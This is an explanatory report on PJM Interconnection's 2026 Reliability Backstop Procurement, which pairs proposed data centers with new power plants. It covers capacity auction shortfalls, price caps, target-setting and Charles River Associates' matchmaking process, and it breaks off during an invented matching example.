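# How PJM's 2026 emergency plan pairs proposed data centers with new power plants

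## What did PJM propose in April 2026, and why?

The Reliability Backstop Procurement is a one-time plan by PJM Interconnection, the operator of the largest power grid in the United States, to secure new electricity supply for data centers. PJM published the first version on April 10, 2026, with a target of 14.9 gigawatts. PJM proposed to spend about six months introducing data center developers to companies that build power plants, hoping they would sign contracts, and then to buy whatever supply the contracts didn't cover. PJM has since redesigned the plan, and the target is now much lower.

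### What PJM runs, and what it cannot order

PJM dates from 1927. It says it serves 67 million people in the District of Columbia and all or parts of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, over 88,417 miles of transmission lines. It directs the flow of power on these lines, runs the wholesale markets where generators sell, and plans new high-voltage lines. It is a nonprofit membership organization (PJM, 2026).

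PJM cannot order anyone to build a power plant. Developers and utilities decide whether to build, and states control siting and permits. PJM can change the terms on which a plant earns money or connects to the grid, but only with permission. Any change to its tariff, the rulebook for its markets, must go to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), as the American Public Power Association reminded its members in January. So when PJM foresees a shortage, its main option is to offer to pay for new supply or help someone else pay for it.

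It pays mostly for capacity, which is a commitment to be able to produce electricity (or to cut demand) when the grid needs it. Energy is the electricity itself. PJM prices capacity per megawatt per day. A plant that runs on only a few very hot afternoons sells little energy, but its capacity is worth a lot because the grid comes closest to running out of power on those afternoons. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

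PJM credits each resource with only the megawatts it expects to be able to rely on, which is less than its full rated output because plants break down, gas supplies freeze and the sun sets. This amount is called accredited capacity, or UCAP. Bresler (2024), then the PJM executive in charge of market services, told state regulators that the current method gives a more accurate picture of what each resource contributes to reliability. If PJM accredited a hypothetical 500-megawatt gas plant at 80 percent, the plant would count for 400 megawatts, and covering a need of 2,000 megawatts would take five such plants instead of four. In April PJM proposed to buy accredited capacity, so 14.9 gigawatts of purchases would have required more than 14.9 gigawatts of rated capacity.

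Most customers never deal with PJM. A load-serving entity buys electricity on their behalf and pays PJM's capacity charges. A distribution utility, which PJM's papers call an electric distribution company or an electric distributor, owns the local wires. Sometimes one company does both jobs. PJM's April plan assigned the cost of new supply to distribution utilities, and the May version moved it to load-serving entities.

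### The forecast gap

In its April 10 paper, *Reliability Backstop Procurement*, PJM projected that it could be 50 to 60 gigawatts short of capacity within a decade. It attributed the shortfall mainly to the growth of large loads and, to a lesser extent, to ordinary growth in demand. A large load is a very large electricity user, usually a data center. PJM's threshold is 50 megawatts.

Aurora Energy Research's *PJM Reliability Backstop Auction Considerations* (2026) puts PJM's peak demand at 156 gigawatts, rising to 183 gigawatts by 2030. The projected gap is between a third and two-fifths of the 156-gigawatt peak. PJM's transmission planners also found a shortage when they tried to model the grid of 2034. Their reliability cases had no solution because there was too little generation to meet a forecast summer demand of 218,339 megawatts, according to Bobbio, Qiu and colleagues (2026) in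 *2026 RTEP*. By August, PJM was telling FERC that data center demand could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038, according to Howland (2026) in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*.

All of these numbers depend on how many announced data centers get built, which nobody knows. Developers can request service for the same project in more than one place, and PJM's Board told staff in January to do more about duplicate requests. Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, reported that by November utilities had cut their large-load forecasts so far that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might buy as little as 630 megawatts. The long-run gap is therefore best read as the shortfall that would occur if the data centers were built without the new power plants.

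The near-term problem was more certain. PJM's capacity auction for the 2027/2028 delivery year was the first to fall short of the reliability requirement, even though PJM bought nearly all the capacity offered. PJM's *Problem/Opportunity Statement* (2026) notes that the tariff allows a backstop purchase only after three consecutive auctions fall short, and only one had. To act sooner, PJM had to ask FERC to approve a tariff change.

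### The Statement of Principles

Much of the pressure to act sooner came from politicians. On January 16, 2026, the White House National Energy Dominance Council, led by Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, and the governors of PJM's states published a Statement of Principles Regarding PJM. Some accounts date the signing to January 15. CBS News reported that Wright and Burgum signed it alongside Glenn Youngkin of Virginia, a Republican, and Wes Moore of Maryland and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, both Democrats. All 13 governors signed it, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability*.

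The law firm's summary in Latham & Watkins' *US Data Center Demand* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the signers wanted PJM to do:

- Hold a backstop auction for new capacity, starting no later than September 2026, and give the winners 15 years of price certainty.
- Charge the cost first to load-serving entities with new data centers that have neither secured their own new capacity nor agreed to have their power cut in a shortage. Any remainder would go to load-serving entities that are still short of capacity.
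- Keep the existing cap and floor on capacity auction prices for two more auctions.
- Count a new large load in the forecast only if the customer has made a verifiable commitment, such as a signed service agreement or collateral.
- Speed up the studies that new power plants need before they can connect, and reform the capacity market in time for an auction then planned for May 2027.

In return, the governors promised to use their authority to ensure that state utility commissions protect residential customers. The Department of Energy's fact sheet *Building A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026) says data centers should pay for generation built on their behalf "whether they show up and use the power or not." The department also referred to more than $15 billion of new "baseload" plants, which can run around the clock.

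The Statement did not bind PJM. The law blog Gravel2Gavel noted that President Trump had used executive orders for other energy matters but chose a non-binding statement for this one. Kent Chandler, a former chairman of Kentucky's utility commission, called the principles "suggestions to PJM" in the R Street Institute's *White House Backs State Govs In Push For PJM Changes*. He also doubted that the governors were offering much, since they have no real authority over their utility commissions. But PJM's Board told staff to prepare a backstop purchase the day the Statement came out, and staff later cited both the Board's instruction and the Statement as reasons for the April proposal.

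The administration and PJM disagreed about what caused the forecast shortfall. The Department of Energy, in its press release *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026), blamed PJM for the closure of nearly 17 gigawatts of reliable plants, while PJM blamed new demand. Both can contribute to a shortfall, but the forecast gap is about three times as large as the closures the department counted, so PJM would be forecasting a serious shortage even if all those plants were still running.

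### The April 10 proposal

In an April 8 letter, Mills (2026), PJM's interim chief executive and Board chair, opened an accelerated consultation with PJM's members. PJM posted its opening proposal on April 10. It scheduled a first presentation for April 16, a vote for May 27, and a filing at FERC for early June.

The proposal had two phases. The first, bilateral matchmaking, would run from September 2026 to March 2027. PJM and Charles River Associates (CRA), a consultancy, would act as confidential intermediaries between large loads and the developers of new supply. The two sides would negotiate their own terms, and either could withdraw. PJM acknowledged that parties already sign such contracts without its help, but it thought it could help through its timing and by arranging deals in which several parties on one side contract with one on the other. It also acknowledged that it had no direct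 experience with such contracts, and it based the six-month period on outside advice.

In March 2027 PJM would open the second phase, a central procurement, to buy what the contracts had not covered. Sellers could offer accredited capacity for terms of 2 to 15 years from new supply able to operate by June 1, 2031. New supply included new plants, expansions, reopened plants and new agreements by customers to cut their demand, but not plants whose owners merely postponed a retirement. PJM said it put contracts first because both generators and large loads had said that direct deals share risk more efficiently and let the parties tailor the costs.

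Many people called this an auction. Latitude Media reported that the energy lawyer Elizabeth Whitney objected that it wasn't one, because PJM has no power of its own to parcel out. Her objection fits the first phase well, but the second would still have been a competition, with PJM taking the cheapest qualifying offers until it reached the target.

PJM described the proposal as in line with the Statement of Principles, and it did share the Statement's aim, but it differed on important details. The signers wanted an auction by September 2026, while PJM scheduled its purchase for March 2027. They wanted 15-year terms, which PJM made optional. They also wanted data centers to bear the cost. PJM would have charged distribution utilities and left the rest to the states, saying it lacked the authority to do more. PJM also declined to give the winners faster connection studies. The delay drew the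 quickest reaction, with FERC's commissioners sharply criticizing the March 2027 date on April 16, according to Energy Central's *PJM Continues Grasping at Straws on Reliability Shortfalls, Co-Located AI Generation*.

The word "emergency" comes from politicians and the press. The Department of Energy asked for an emergency auction, and Bloomberg's *PJM Targets 15 Gigawatts of New Power for Data Center Boom* (Malik and Chediak, 2026) called the April paper an emergency proposal. PJM described the purchase as a "one-time, transitional procurement," not a long-term fix, and said a wider review of its markets should proceed in parallel.

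### Where the 14.9 gigawatts came from

PJM arrived at the target by subtracting one forecast from another:

Initial target = forecast large load in summer 2029 − forecast large load in summer 2026 ≈ 14.9 gigawatts

Both numbers came from PJM's 2026 load forecast. PJM stopped at 2029 because it considered that year's estimate the firmest for large loads and later years too uncertain. It left out utilities that supply their own capacity outside the auction. It did the subtraction separately for each local area, and the results varied widely. In slides presented on April 16, PJM (2026) attributed 3,322.3 megawatts to AEP's Ohio territory, 1,687 to PPL's territory in Pennsylvania, 92 to Baltimore Gas and Electric, and none to several other areas.

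The 14.9 gigawatts was the amount of new large load PJM expected over three years. PJM proposed to match all of it with new capacity, regardless of which other plants opened or closed in the meantime. Because the formula leaves out supply, the figure doesn't estimate how short the grid would be in 2029. The new capacity would have covered 25 to 30 percent of the ten-year gap.

The result also depends heavily on the end year. PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement Design* (2026), a presentation from May, repeats the subtraction with 2028 in place of 2029 and gives about 9 gigawatts (19,557 megawatts minus 10,523.8). So nearly 6 of the original 14.9 gigawatts, about two-fifths, depended on what forecasters expected between summer 2028 and summer 2029.

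PJM called its figure an initial target because the distribution utilities would set the final one. In a February working paper, PJM (2026) had suggested that those who nominate large loads for the forecast might be best placed to decide how much capacity to buy. Under the April plan, a utility could lower its share for data centers that had signed their own supply contracts or were willing to have their power cut, and for projects that did not belong in the forecast. It could raise its share for projects PJM had missed or to cover growth among its ordinary customers. PJM gave an example with three hypothetical utilities and an initial target of 10,000 megawatts. One keeps its share at 1,000 megawatts, another raises its share from 1,000 to 2,000, and the third lowers its share from 8,000 to 5,000, which makes the final target 8,000 megawatts.

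Utilities had good reason to cut their forecasts. Each would pay for its share of the central procurement, so a utility that had included a speculative data center in its forecast would have to decide whether to commit its customers' money to it. Utility Dive reported that the Jefferies analysts expected utilities to become more cautious for this reason, and expected states to push back too. Utilities did become more cautious. In May, PJM dropped the formula and instead tied the target to the shortfall in its next capacity auction.

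### Timeline, January to December 2026

- January 16: The White House council and the governors publish the Statement of Principles. PJM's Board orders work on a backstop purchase.
- April 10: PJM proposes matchmaking followed by a central procurement, with a target of 14.9 gigawatts.
- April 28: FERC extends the auction price cap and floor for two delivery years, according to the Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026).
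- May 6: CRA's request for information closes with about 450 responses.
- May 27: PJM redesigns the plan in PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), with both parts now running in parallel and bidding due in September.
- June 9: CRA invites proposals for the matchmaking, with responses due on July 21.
- June 10: FERC has approved a separate fast track for up to 10 power projects a year, reports Howland (2026), in *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*.
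- July 17: The 2028/2029 capacity auction has fallen short, and FERC's chairman speaks of "alarm bells," reports Howland (2026), in *PJM capacity auction results compound ‘alarm bells’*.
- July 31: PJM files the plan at FERC with a target of 6,831 megawatts, according to its fact sheet, PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026).
- September 29: FERC accepts the plan but suspends it for five months over cost allocation, exit terms and collateral, reports Duwve (2026).
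- September 30: PJM has delayed the bidding due to open that day, reports Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*.
- October 9: FERC rejects PJM's separate plan to cut power to new data centers first in a shortage, according to Gayed (2026), in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*.
- October 29: PJM files an amended plan, with bidding from March 1, 2027, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026).
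- November 3: Howland reports the Jefferies estimate that the purchase could shrink to 630 megawatts.
- December 2: PJM would have finished choosing suppliers by this date under the July filing.

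## How does PJM normally pay for power plants, and why did that fall short?

Power plants earn money by selling energy, and PJM designed its capacity payments to supplement that income. It sets these payments in auctions that each cover one delivery year. In the two most recent auctions, PJM paid the highest price its rules allowed, bought nearly everything on offer, and still came up more than 6,000 megawatts short.

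### How the auction sets a price

The Troutman Energy Report and PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) describe the mechanics, which come down to five steps:

1. PJM forecasts peak demand for the delivery year and adds a reserve, which gives the reliability requirement.
2. PJM draws a demand curve. Nobody bids to buy. PJM itself decides what it will pay for each quantity of capacity. The price is highest when capacity is scarce and falls as the total grows.
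3. Suppliers offer accredited megawatts at a price, and PJM sorts the offers from cheapest to most expensive.
4. PJM sets the price where the sorted offers meet the demand curve. If the offers run out first, PJM goes straight up from the last megawatt to the demand curve and uses the price there.
5. Every supplier whose offer PJM accepts gets that same price.

A plant that offered its capacity at $50 gets $325 if that is the clearing price. An owner with many plants therefore has a reason to raise its offers on some of them, to push up the price for all. PJM guards against this by testing whether it could meet its requirement without the three largest suppliers. In July 2026 it could not, so PJM limited the offers for existing plants.

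Utilities that supply their own capacity committed another 10,864 megawatts outside the auction for 2028/2029. Other customers have contracts or plants of their own that shield them from the auction price, so PJM (2026) warned that customers will pay less than the auction's headline value of $16.4 billion.

A supplier that sells in the auction commits for a single delivery year. The next year it sells again, at whatever the new price is.

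PJM is supposed to hold the auction three years before the delivery year. According to S&P Global, the designers assumed that most new plants would take about four years to develop, so a developer could sell capacity a year into the work and still open on time. Disputes at FERC over state clean energy subsidies then repeatedly delayed the auctions. A FERC commissioner traced the problem to a complaint from March 2016, and wrote that PJM had been in "a constant state of triage" since FERC ordered it to pause its auctions. PJM held the 2026/2027 auction less than a year before the delivery year began, and the 2028/2029 auction about 23 months before. PJM aims to restore the three-year lead in May 2027, with the auction for 2030/2031.

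### What a 100-megawatt plant earns

At the latest clearing price, a plant with 100 megawatts of accredited capacity earns:

100 megawatts × $325 per megawatt-day × 365 days ≈ $11.9 million a year

A plant with a rated output of 100 megawatts earns less than one accredited for 100 megawatts. PJM bases its price limits on a hypothetical new plant, for which $325 per accredited megawatt per day equals $256.75 per megawatt of rated output. That implies accreditation of 79 percent, at which a 100-megawatt plant would earn about $9.4 million a year.

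That is a small sum next to the cost of building a plant. The bank BNP Paribas used a figure of about $3,000 per kilowatt for a large gas plant, according to Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*. At that rate, 100 megawatts would cost $300 million, and capacity payments of $9.4 million a year would take 32 years to cover it, before interest. The owner would also earn energy revenue, so this comparison overstates the problem, but the $9.4 million isn't guaranteed. In 2024/2025, the capacity price was $28.92 per megawatt-day, and 100 accredited megawatts earned about $1.1 million.

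### The auctions that fell short

For years the auction had the opposite problem. From 2018/2019 to 2024/2025, the price never went above $165, and PJM's reserve margin, the amount by which supply exceeds forecast peak demand, stayed at about 20 percent or more, well above target. The price then rose more than ninefold in one auction, to $269.92 for 2025/2026, and every auction since has cleared at the cap.

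| Delivery year | Auction held | Price per megawatt-day | Reserve margin (target) | Compared with requirement | New capacity bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/2027 | July 2025 | $329.17 | 18.9% (18.6%) | 139 MW above | 2,668 MW |
| 2027/2028 | December 2025 | $333.44 | 14.9% (20.0%) | 6,623 MW below | 774 MW |
| 2028/2029 | July 2026 | $325.00 | 14.7% (20.0%) | 6,831 MW below | 525 MW |

The 2027/2028 auction was the first to fall short. PJM's forecast of peak demand was about 5,250 megawatts higher than in the previous auction, and data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 megawatts of the increase, the American Public Power Association reported. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) puts the shortfall at 6,517 megawatts, slightly lower than it would otherwise be because the report counts some customers who had agreed to cut their use when prices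 rise.

A shortfall in the auction means PJM would run the grid with smaller reserves and a higher risk of blackouts, though not that blackouts are certain. Bresler, the PJM executive, said in December 2025 that he expected the system to come very close to its reliability standard in 2027/2028. PJM expected its demand forecast to come down, some owners might postpone retiring their plants, and some plants that could not sell a full year of capacity would still run in winter. PJM will also hold a smaller follow-up auction for that year in February 2027.

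The 2028/2029 result was a little worse, although PJM bought 3,733 megawatts more in the auction than it had the year before. The reliability requirement had risen by 3,613 megawatts, and the capacity that utilities supply for themselves had shrunk. About a third of the rise in the requirement came from higher forecast demand. The rest came from an increase, from 0.926 to 0.9401, in the factor PJM uses to convert peak demand into a requirement for accredited capacity.

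Changes in accounting also explain much of the extra supply. PJM told Power Magazine that about 2,800 megawatts came from higher accreditation of existing gas plants and about 2,000 from coal plants that had switched to gas. Other gas plants returned after sitting out the previous auction. New plants supplied 317 megawatts and upgrades another 208, together less than half a percent of what PJM bought. At 525 megawatts a year, PJM would need 13 years to close the gap, even if demand stopped growing and no plants closed.

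Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy Research said the result showed that the system doesn't work to bring new capacity online, and she warned of "an intervention doom loop" (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*).

### The price cap and floor

The price would have been much higher without a cap. The current limits stem from a complaint that Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed at FERC in December 2024. After a settlement, PJM asked FERC to lower the price cap from about $500 to about $325 per megawatt-day and add a floor of about $175 for the 2026/2027 and 2027/2028 delivery years. FERC agreed, and on April 28, 2026 it extended both limits to 2028/2029 and 2029/2030. Both limits change slightly each year with the accreditation of PJM's hypothetical plant, which is why the price fell from $333.44 to $325 while the shortage got worse. The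 floor protects suppliers from a collapse in prices, but it hasn't taken effect so far because all three auctions under these limits have cleared at the cap.

PJM argued for the extension on the grounds that rapid demand growth, plant retirements and slow construction had left the market so tight that customers needed protection while PJM worked on wider reforms. FERC accepted that the limits would reduce volatility in the meantime. Camacho (2026), in *FERC extends PJM electricity price cap into 2030*, called the decision a win for the White House and the region's governors.

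A more specific argument, which Bresler made to reporters in July, is that developers can't build fast enough to take advantage of a higher price. With less than two years between the auction and the delivery year, most of the extra money would go to existing plants.

PJM's simulation of the July auction supports this. Without the cap and floor, the price would have been $554.72 across most of the region and $776.69 around Chicago. The total would have been $29.7 billion, which is $13.3 billion more than the actual total, and PJM would have bought about 77 more megawatts. The simulation reuses the offers suppliers made, and PJM says it does not know how they would have bid without the cap. But even if PJM had accepted every megawatt on offer, it would have been more than 5,500 megawatts short.

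The cap did more harm in the previous auction. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) shows that 809.6 megawatts, about an eighth of the shortfall, went unsold because their owners asked for more than the $333.44 cap. PJM's later inquiry found that some owners had based their offers on what they could earn from neighboring grids, so a cap in PJM can push existing capacity to those grids.

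The more serious objection is that the cap could discourage companies from starting new plants. PJM has acknowledged that a cap below its normal demand curve can reduce investment. How much it does so depends on what investors expect after the current limits expire. PJM estimates that a new plant now takes 44 months to develop, so one begun in July 2026 would open around March 2030, about three months before the end of the last capped delivery year, and would earn nearly all of its income after that. If investors believed the cap would end on schedule, it should hardly affect them. But FERC has already extended it once, and investors can reasonably expect politicians to ask for another extension if prices are still high.

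The FERC commissioner voted for the extension but had a similar worry. The commissioner wrote that extending the limits without changes to PJM's market and to state permitting and procurement "will only make the situation in PJM more challenging."

### Why so few new plants?

There are several explanations, and they don't all hold up equally well.

A common criticism is that one-year payments are a poor way to finance a plant that lasts for decades. PJM largely accepts this. In its inquiry into the first shortfall, it wrote that the capacity market was never meant to finance, by itself, a $2.5 billion project that takes about five years to build. PJM's Board has also said that the market may not provide steady enough revenue on its own. In *The capacity market crisis is a design problem*, Greene and Willey (2026) similarly blame the price spikes on too much dependence on spot prices, but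 they defend competition itself.

But the one-year commitment alone can't explain the shortfall, because PJM had it during an earlier building boom. Owners closed about 54 gigawatts of plants between 2011 and 2023, and PJM says new gas plants replaced the old coal ones. Demand was roughly flat then, and turbines were easier to get. A plant now costs more and takes longer to build, so its owner has more money at stake before learning what the plant will be paid in its second year. To address this, the 2026 plan offers commitments of up to 15 years.

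Investors also have to guess what the rules will be. Over the past decade PJM has changed its minimum offer prices, its limits on existing plants' offers, and its method of accreditation. PJM concedes that it started many of these changes itself. New Jersey's regulators similarly concluded in August that new supply is an unappealing investment because nobody knows how many data centers will come and because PJM is considering major reforms (State of New Jersey, *An Investigation of PJMs Capacity Market*, 2026). The rules may change again. Howland (2026), in *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes*, reported that the utility company Exelon had asked FERC to order a "prompt" auction, held shortly before the delivery year. That would abandon the three-year lead PJM has spent years trying to restore.

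It's hard to say how many megawatts this uncertainty keeps from being built, but the physical delays are easier to measure. PJM found that the wait for gas turbines and for the large transformers that connect a plant to the grid had grown from 18 months to between three and four years. The development schedule for a new plant had grown from 24 months to 44, which adds interest to pay before the plant earns anything. Large data centers, by comparison, can come online in 12 to 18 months.

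Permitting is another obstacle. It caused 29 percent of the changes that developers in PJM made to their construction milestones between 2023 and 2025. About 57 gigawatts of projects have finished PJM's connection studies and have signed, or could have signed, an agreement, but many have stalled. Since 2020, developers have canceled signed agreements for about 24 gigawatts, including 13.5 gigawatts of gas. PJM has an interest in citing these figures because critics have long blamed its slow interconnection queue. The 57 gigawatts also exclude earlier projects that developers gave up on while waiting.

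The drop in new capacity from 2,668 megawatts to 525 mostly reflects decisions that developers made when PJM had plenty of power and paid little for more. PJM says that a project able to open by June 2027 probably entered the queue between 2015 and 2021, so its developer saw much lower prices. The three auctions for 2022/2023 to 2024/2025 all cleared at $50 or less. Prices first jumped in mid-2024, and a developer who reacted at once and needed 44 months would have opened a plant in early 2028, just before the 2028/2029 delivery year.

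This means the last two auctions are weak evidence that high prices don't work, though much better evidence that they don't work quickly. The Electric Power Supply Association, which represents competitive generators, argues that developers are already responding, and points to 811 projects totaling about 220 gigawatts in PJM's latest round of connection requests. Those requests show real interest, but many projects with signed agreements have been canceled, so it would be a mistake to count on most of the 811 being built.

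### How much data centers added to the cost

PJM's independent watchdog, Monitoring Analytics (usually called the Market Monitor), estimates what each auction would have cost without data centers in the demand forecast. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion of the July 2026 auction's $16.4 billion cost, or 38 percent. Over the last four auctions, the figure was $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion, or 46 percent.

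These shares are far larger than data centers' share of electricity use, which PJM puts at a little over 7 percent of the region's energy. One reason is that the auction has a single clearing price, so extra demand raises the price of every megawatt PJM buys, including those that serve homes and ordinary businesses. The other reason is that PJM buys capacity for data centers it expects as well as those already running. Utility Dive reported that the Market Monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the December 2025 auction's cost to data centers, including about $6.2 billion for data centers not yet built.

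*Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) gives a much smaller share, but it covers all wholesale power costs in 2026 up to late August, while the auction estimates cover only capacity. Those wholesale costs had risen 46 percent to $56.7 billion.

The Market Monitor's method measures what data centers added, taking everything else that had happened as given. The same calculation for closed power plants would also produce a large number, so the estimate doesn't settle who is to blame for the shortage. It does show why customers' advocates object to paying for demand that may never arrive. If a data center is canceled after the auction, other customers have already paid a higher price because the forecast included it.

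Bowring proposes taking data centers out of the regular auction. They would contract for their own generation, and PJM would hold separate auctions for those that can't.

### The 2029/2030 auction

That proposal has led to a dispute over the next auction. Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026) reported that, as of December 2, 2026, PJM planned to hold the 2029/2030 auction on December 9.

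Consumer advocates asked PJM on November 18 to delay its base capacity auction. The Market Monitor also wanted PJM to wait until it had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). The Board refused. Its chair, Paula Conboy, wrote that PJM had set the date in November 2024, that a change days before the auction would disrupt the market, and that the price cap already protected customers. She also warned that PJM might buy too little capacity if it left data centers out.

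The advocates, from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio, then asked FERC to postpone the auction and order a separate one for data centers. They noted that the delivery year was two and a half years away, and that PJM had held recent auctions much closer to their delivery years. They also warned that FERC might be unable to undo the results. PJM's lawyers replied that such a "sweeping change" didn't belong in an emergency proceeding, and that uncertainty about data centers was like any other uncertainty in a forecast.

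The comparison with other forecasts is hard to accept because data centers account for nearly all of one year's growth in expected demand. Conboy's concern about buying too little is stronger, because data centers that get built will draw power whether or not PJM has bought capacity for them. If the auction goes ahead and misses the target reserve margin by more than one percentage point, it will be the third in a row to do so. Three such misses in a row are the condition for a backstop purchase under PJM's original rules.

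## How does PJM match a data center with a power plant?

In the matchmaking process, PJM's consultant, CRA, collects details from the developers of data centers and power plants, works out which of them could plausibly do business, and introduces them. In its capacity auction, by contrast, PJM buys capacity for everyone at once and passes on the bill, so no data center deals with a particular power plant.

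PJM gave few details at first. In April, Calibrant Energy asked PJM to explain how the matching would work (PJM, *Stakeholder Feedback on Reliability Backstop Procurement*, 2026). CRA explained most of it in slides that PJM (2026) posted for a May 27 meeting, and the rest in a June 9 request for proposals.

### Who can take part

Charles River Associates' *PJM Reliability Backstop Procurement Bilateral Request for Proposal (RFP)* (2026) is open to generation developers, asset owners, data center developers, utilities, large industrial users and hyperscalers (the companies that run the biggest cloud computing networks). A utility or load-serving entity that needs supply for its future customers fills in the same form as a data center developer.

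Sellers can offer only new supply, according to PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement Fact Sheet*. In April, PJM described the sellers as new generation. By late May, it had added storage and customers who agree to cut their demand.

Utility Dive's *PSEG offers data center supply proposals in PJM’s bilateral contracting process* (2026) reported in early August that PSEG Power, which owns nuclear capacity in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, had submitted several supply proposals to the matchmaking. The company was also talking to potential customers about the output of its existing reactors. A contract for that output might suit both sides, but it wouldn't belong in the matchmaking, because it would give a data center power that other customers already rely on without reducing the region's shortage.

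### What each side has to disclose

Charles River Associates (CRA) had already surveyed the industry in April. The survey, *PJM Reliability Backstop* (2026), was voluntary, and companies could skip questions or give a range instead of a number. CRA also asked developers with several projects in the same PJM zone (roughly a utility's service area) to report them as a combined total where they could. The responses were enough to gauge interest but not to pair individual data centers with power plants.

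In June CRA asked for a separate row for each project and marked every field on the supply and load response forms as mandatory, strongly recommended or optional. A project missing a mandatory field can't enter the matching pool. A project missing a strongly recommended field gets a lower "conversion score", CRA's estimate of how likely an introduction is to end in a contract, and may get fewer introductions.

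The request requires plant developers to give their number in the interconnection queue, how far PJM's studies have progressed, their earliest opening date and the kind of contract they prefer. Data center developers must give the load they have requested, their expected contribution to peak demand, the earliest and latest dates they would accept for new supply to start, how quickly their demand will grow, and how far along the project is. CRA also asks both for the shortest and longest contracts they would accept, their credit ratings and their financial backing.

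The May slides rank this information by how much it matters to a match:

| Used for | From the plant developer | From the data center developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling out pairs | Zone, rated capacity, queue position, possible opening dates | Zone and distribution utility, requested and peak load, existing supply, construction phases, dates |
| Scoring the rest | Preferred contract and length, willingness to split output, credit demands | Preferred contract and length, credit profile, available guarantees |
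| Refining the shortlist | Room to expand, special considerations | Preferred technology, special considerations |

CRA gives potential partners only each other's contact information, and only under a written confidentiality agreement. These June terms are stricter than the April ones, in which CRA reserved the right to show survey responses to "limited parties" for screening. CRA and PJM may still publish anonymous totals, and PJM must hand over information if the law requires it.

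A data center developer therefore learns which company is proposing a plant but has to ask for all other details. The two companies can sign their own nondisclosure agreement before they go further. The secrecy protects their plans, but it also prevents both from seeing which projects CRA left off its list or checking whether CRA was right to exclude them.

Price is not among CRA's listed criteria. Two projects can be in the same zone, open in the same year and have excellent credit, but their owners may learn at the first meeting that their prices differ by hundreds of dollars per megawatt-day.

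### How CRA narrows the list

CRA first discards the pairs that can't work. The May slides name location, timing and minimum scale as pass-or-fail tests. If the grid can't deliver the power, or the plant would open long after the data center needs it, there is no match. (Another of the slides lists "product definition," or what exactly the two sides are trading, in place of minimum scale.)

CRA then scores the remaining pairs on how likely they are to sign a contract. It looks at how well the quantities fit, whether the two sides want contracts of similar length and type, and whether the buyer's credit is good enough. Credit matters because a plant developer usually borrows most of the construction money against the income it expects from the contract, and the lender wants to know that the buyer will still be paying in year ten. A data center company without a credit rating may still qualify,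 because CRA also counts a parent company's guarantee, a bank's letter of credit or a cash deposit. CRA also considers whether the plant has its own financing.

Finally, CRA draws up a shortlist from the best-scoring pairs, considering technology preferences, how mature each project is, and whether it could expand later. It sends each data center developer a list of suppliers and helps arrange the first meeting.

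The June request lists five "dimensions" of a match, in no particular order, and says CRA won't rely on a single score. CRA may also consider matters that don't fit in a form, such as a company's particular constraints. The three stages are best understood as the order in which CRA works, with a good deal of judgment at each one.

The two documents differ most on location. In the May slides, it is a strict requirement. In June, CRA said it would give priority to projects in the same zone or electrically close to each other, but it reserved the right to ignore location in later rounds for data centers that need only accredited capacity. These data centers only have to show that they have added enough capacity to the region, so on paper they can use a plant several states away. Location matters more when a data center wants a plant's electricity, because the grid has to carry it from one to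 the other.

PJM's own purchase also ignores location, but PJM's *Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026), in the version for a June 10 meeting, warns that data centers would face a higher risk of local power cuts if the new plants turn out to be in the wrong places. A data center that contracts with a distant plant would probably face the same risk.

Charles River Associates (CRA) can match a data center with several plants, and several data centers can share one plant. This flexibility is almost necessary because the data centers tend to be larger than the supply projects. CRA's *PJM Reliability Backstop RFI Summary* (2026) gives an average of about 850 megawatts for the data centers in the spring survey and about 350 for the supply projects. The medians are closer, at 300 and 200 megawatts, but many data centers would need two or three plants.

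CRA also compares all feasible pairs at once instead of finding the best plant for one data center and then moving on to the next. Its stated goal is to maximize the megawatts that end up in signed contracts. The slides give no formula, but one simple way to express the goal is:

Expected signed megawatts = the sum, over all matched pairs, of megawatts matched × chance that the pair signs

Megawatts that find no partner, or whose owners can't agree on terms, go back into the pool for another round.

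### An invented example

Suppose three data centers and three supply projects respond. The names and numbers are made up. The table gives each data center's need in accredited megawatts. Data center A, for instance, expects peak demand of about 319 megawatts, and multiplying that by PJM's 2028/2029 factor of 0.9401 gives 300 accredited megawatts.

| Project | Accredited megawatts | Zone | Date | Credit |
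|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center A | Needs 300 | East | By June 2031 | Strong rating |
| Data center B | Needs 200 | East | By June 2031 | No rating, offers a letter of credit |
| Data center C | Needs 150 | West | By June 2030 | Strong rating |
| Gas plant | Offers 400 | East | Opens December 2029 | Accepts a letter of credit |
| Battery | Offers 100 | East | Opens June 2029 | Wants a buyer with a strong rating |
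| Nuclear upgrade | Offers 250 | West | Opens December 2031 | Accepts a letter of credit |

All six would accept a ten-year contract. A and B want electricity as well as capacity, while C wants only capacity. The gas plant's owner is willing to split its output but won't sign for less than 50 megawatts.

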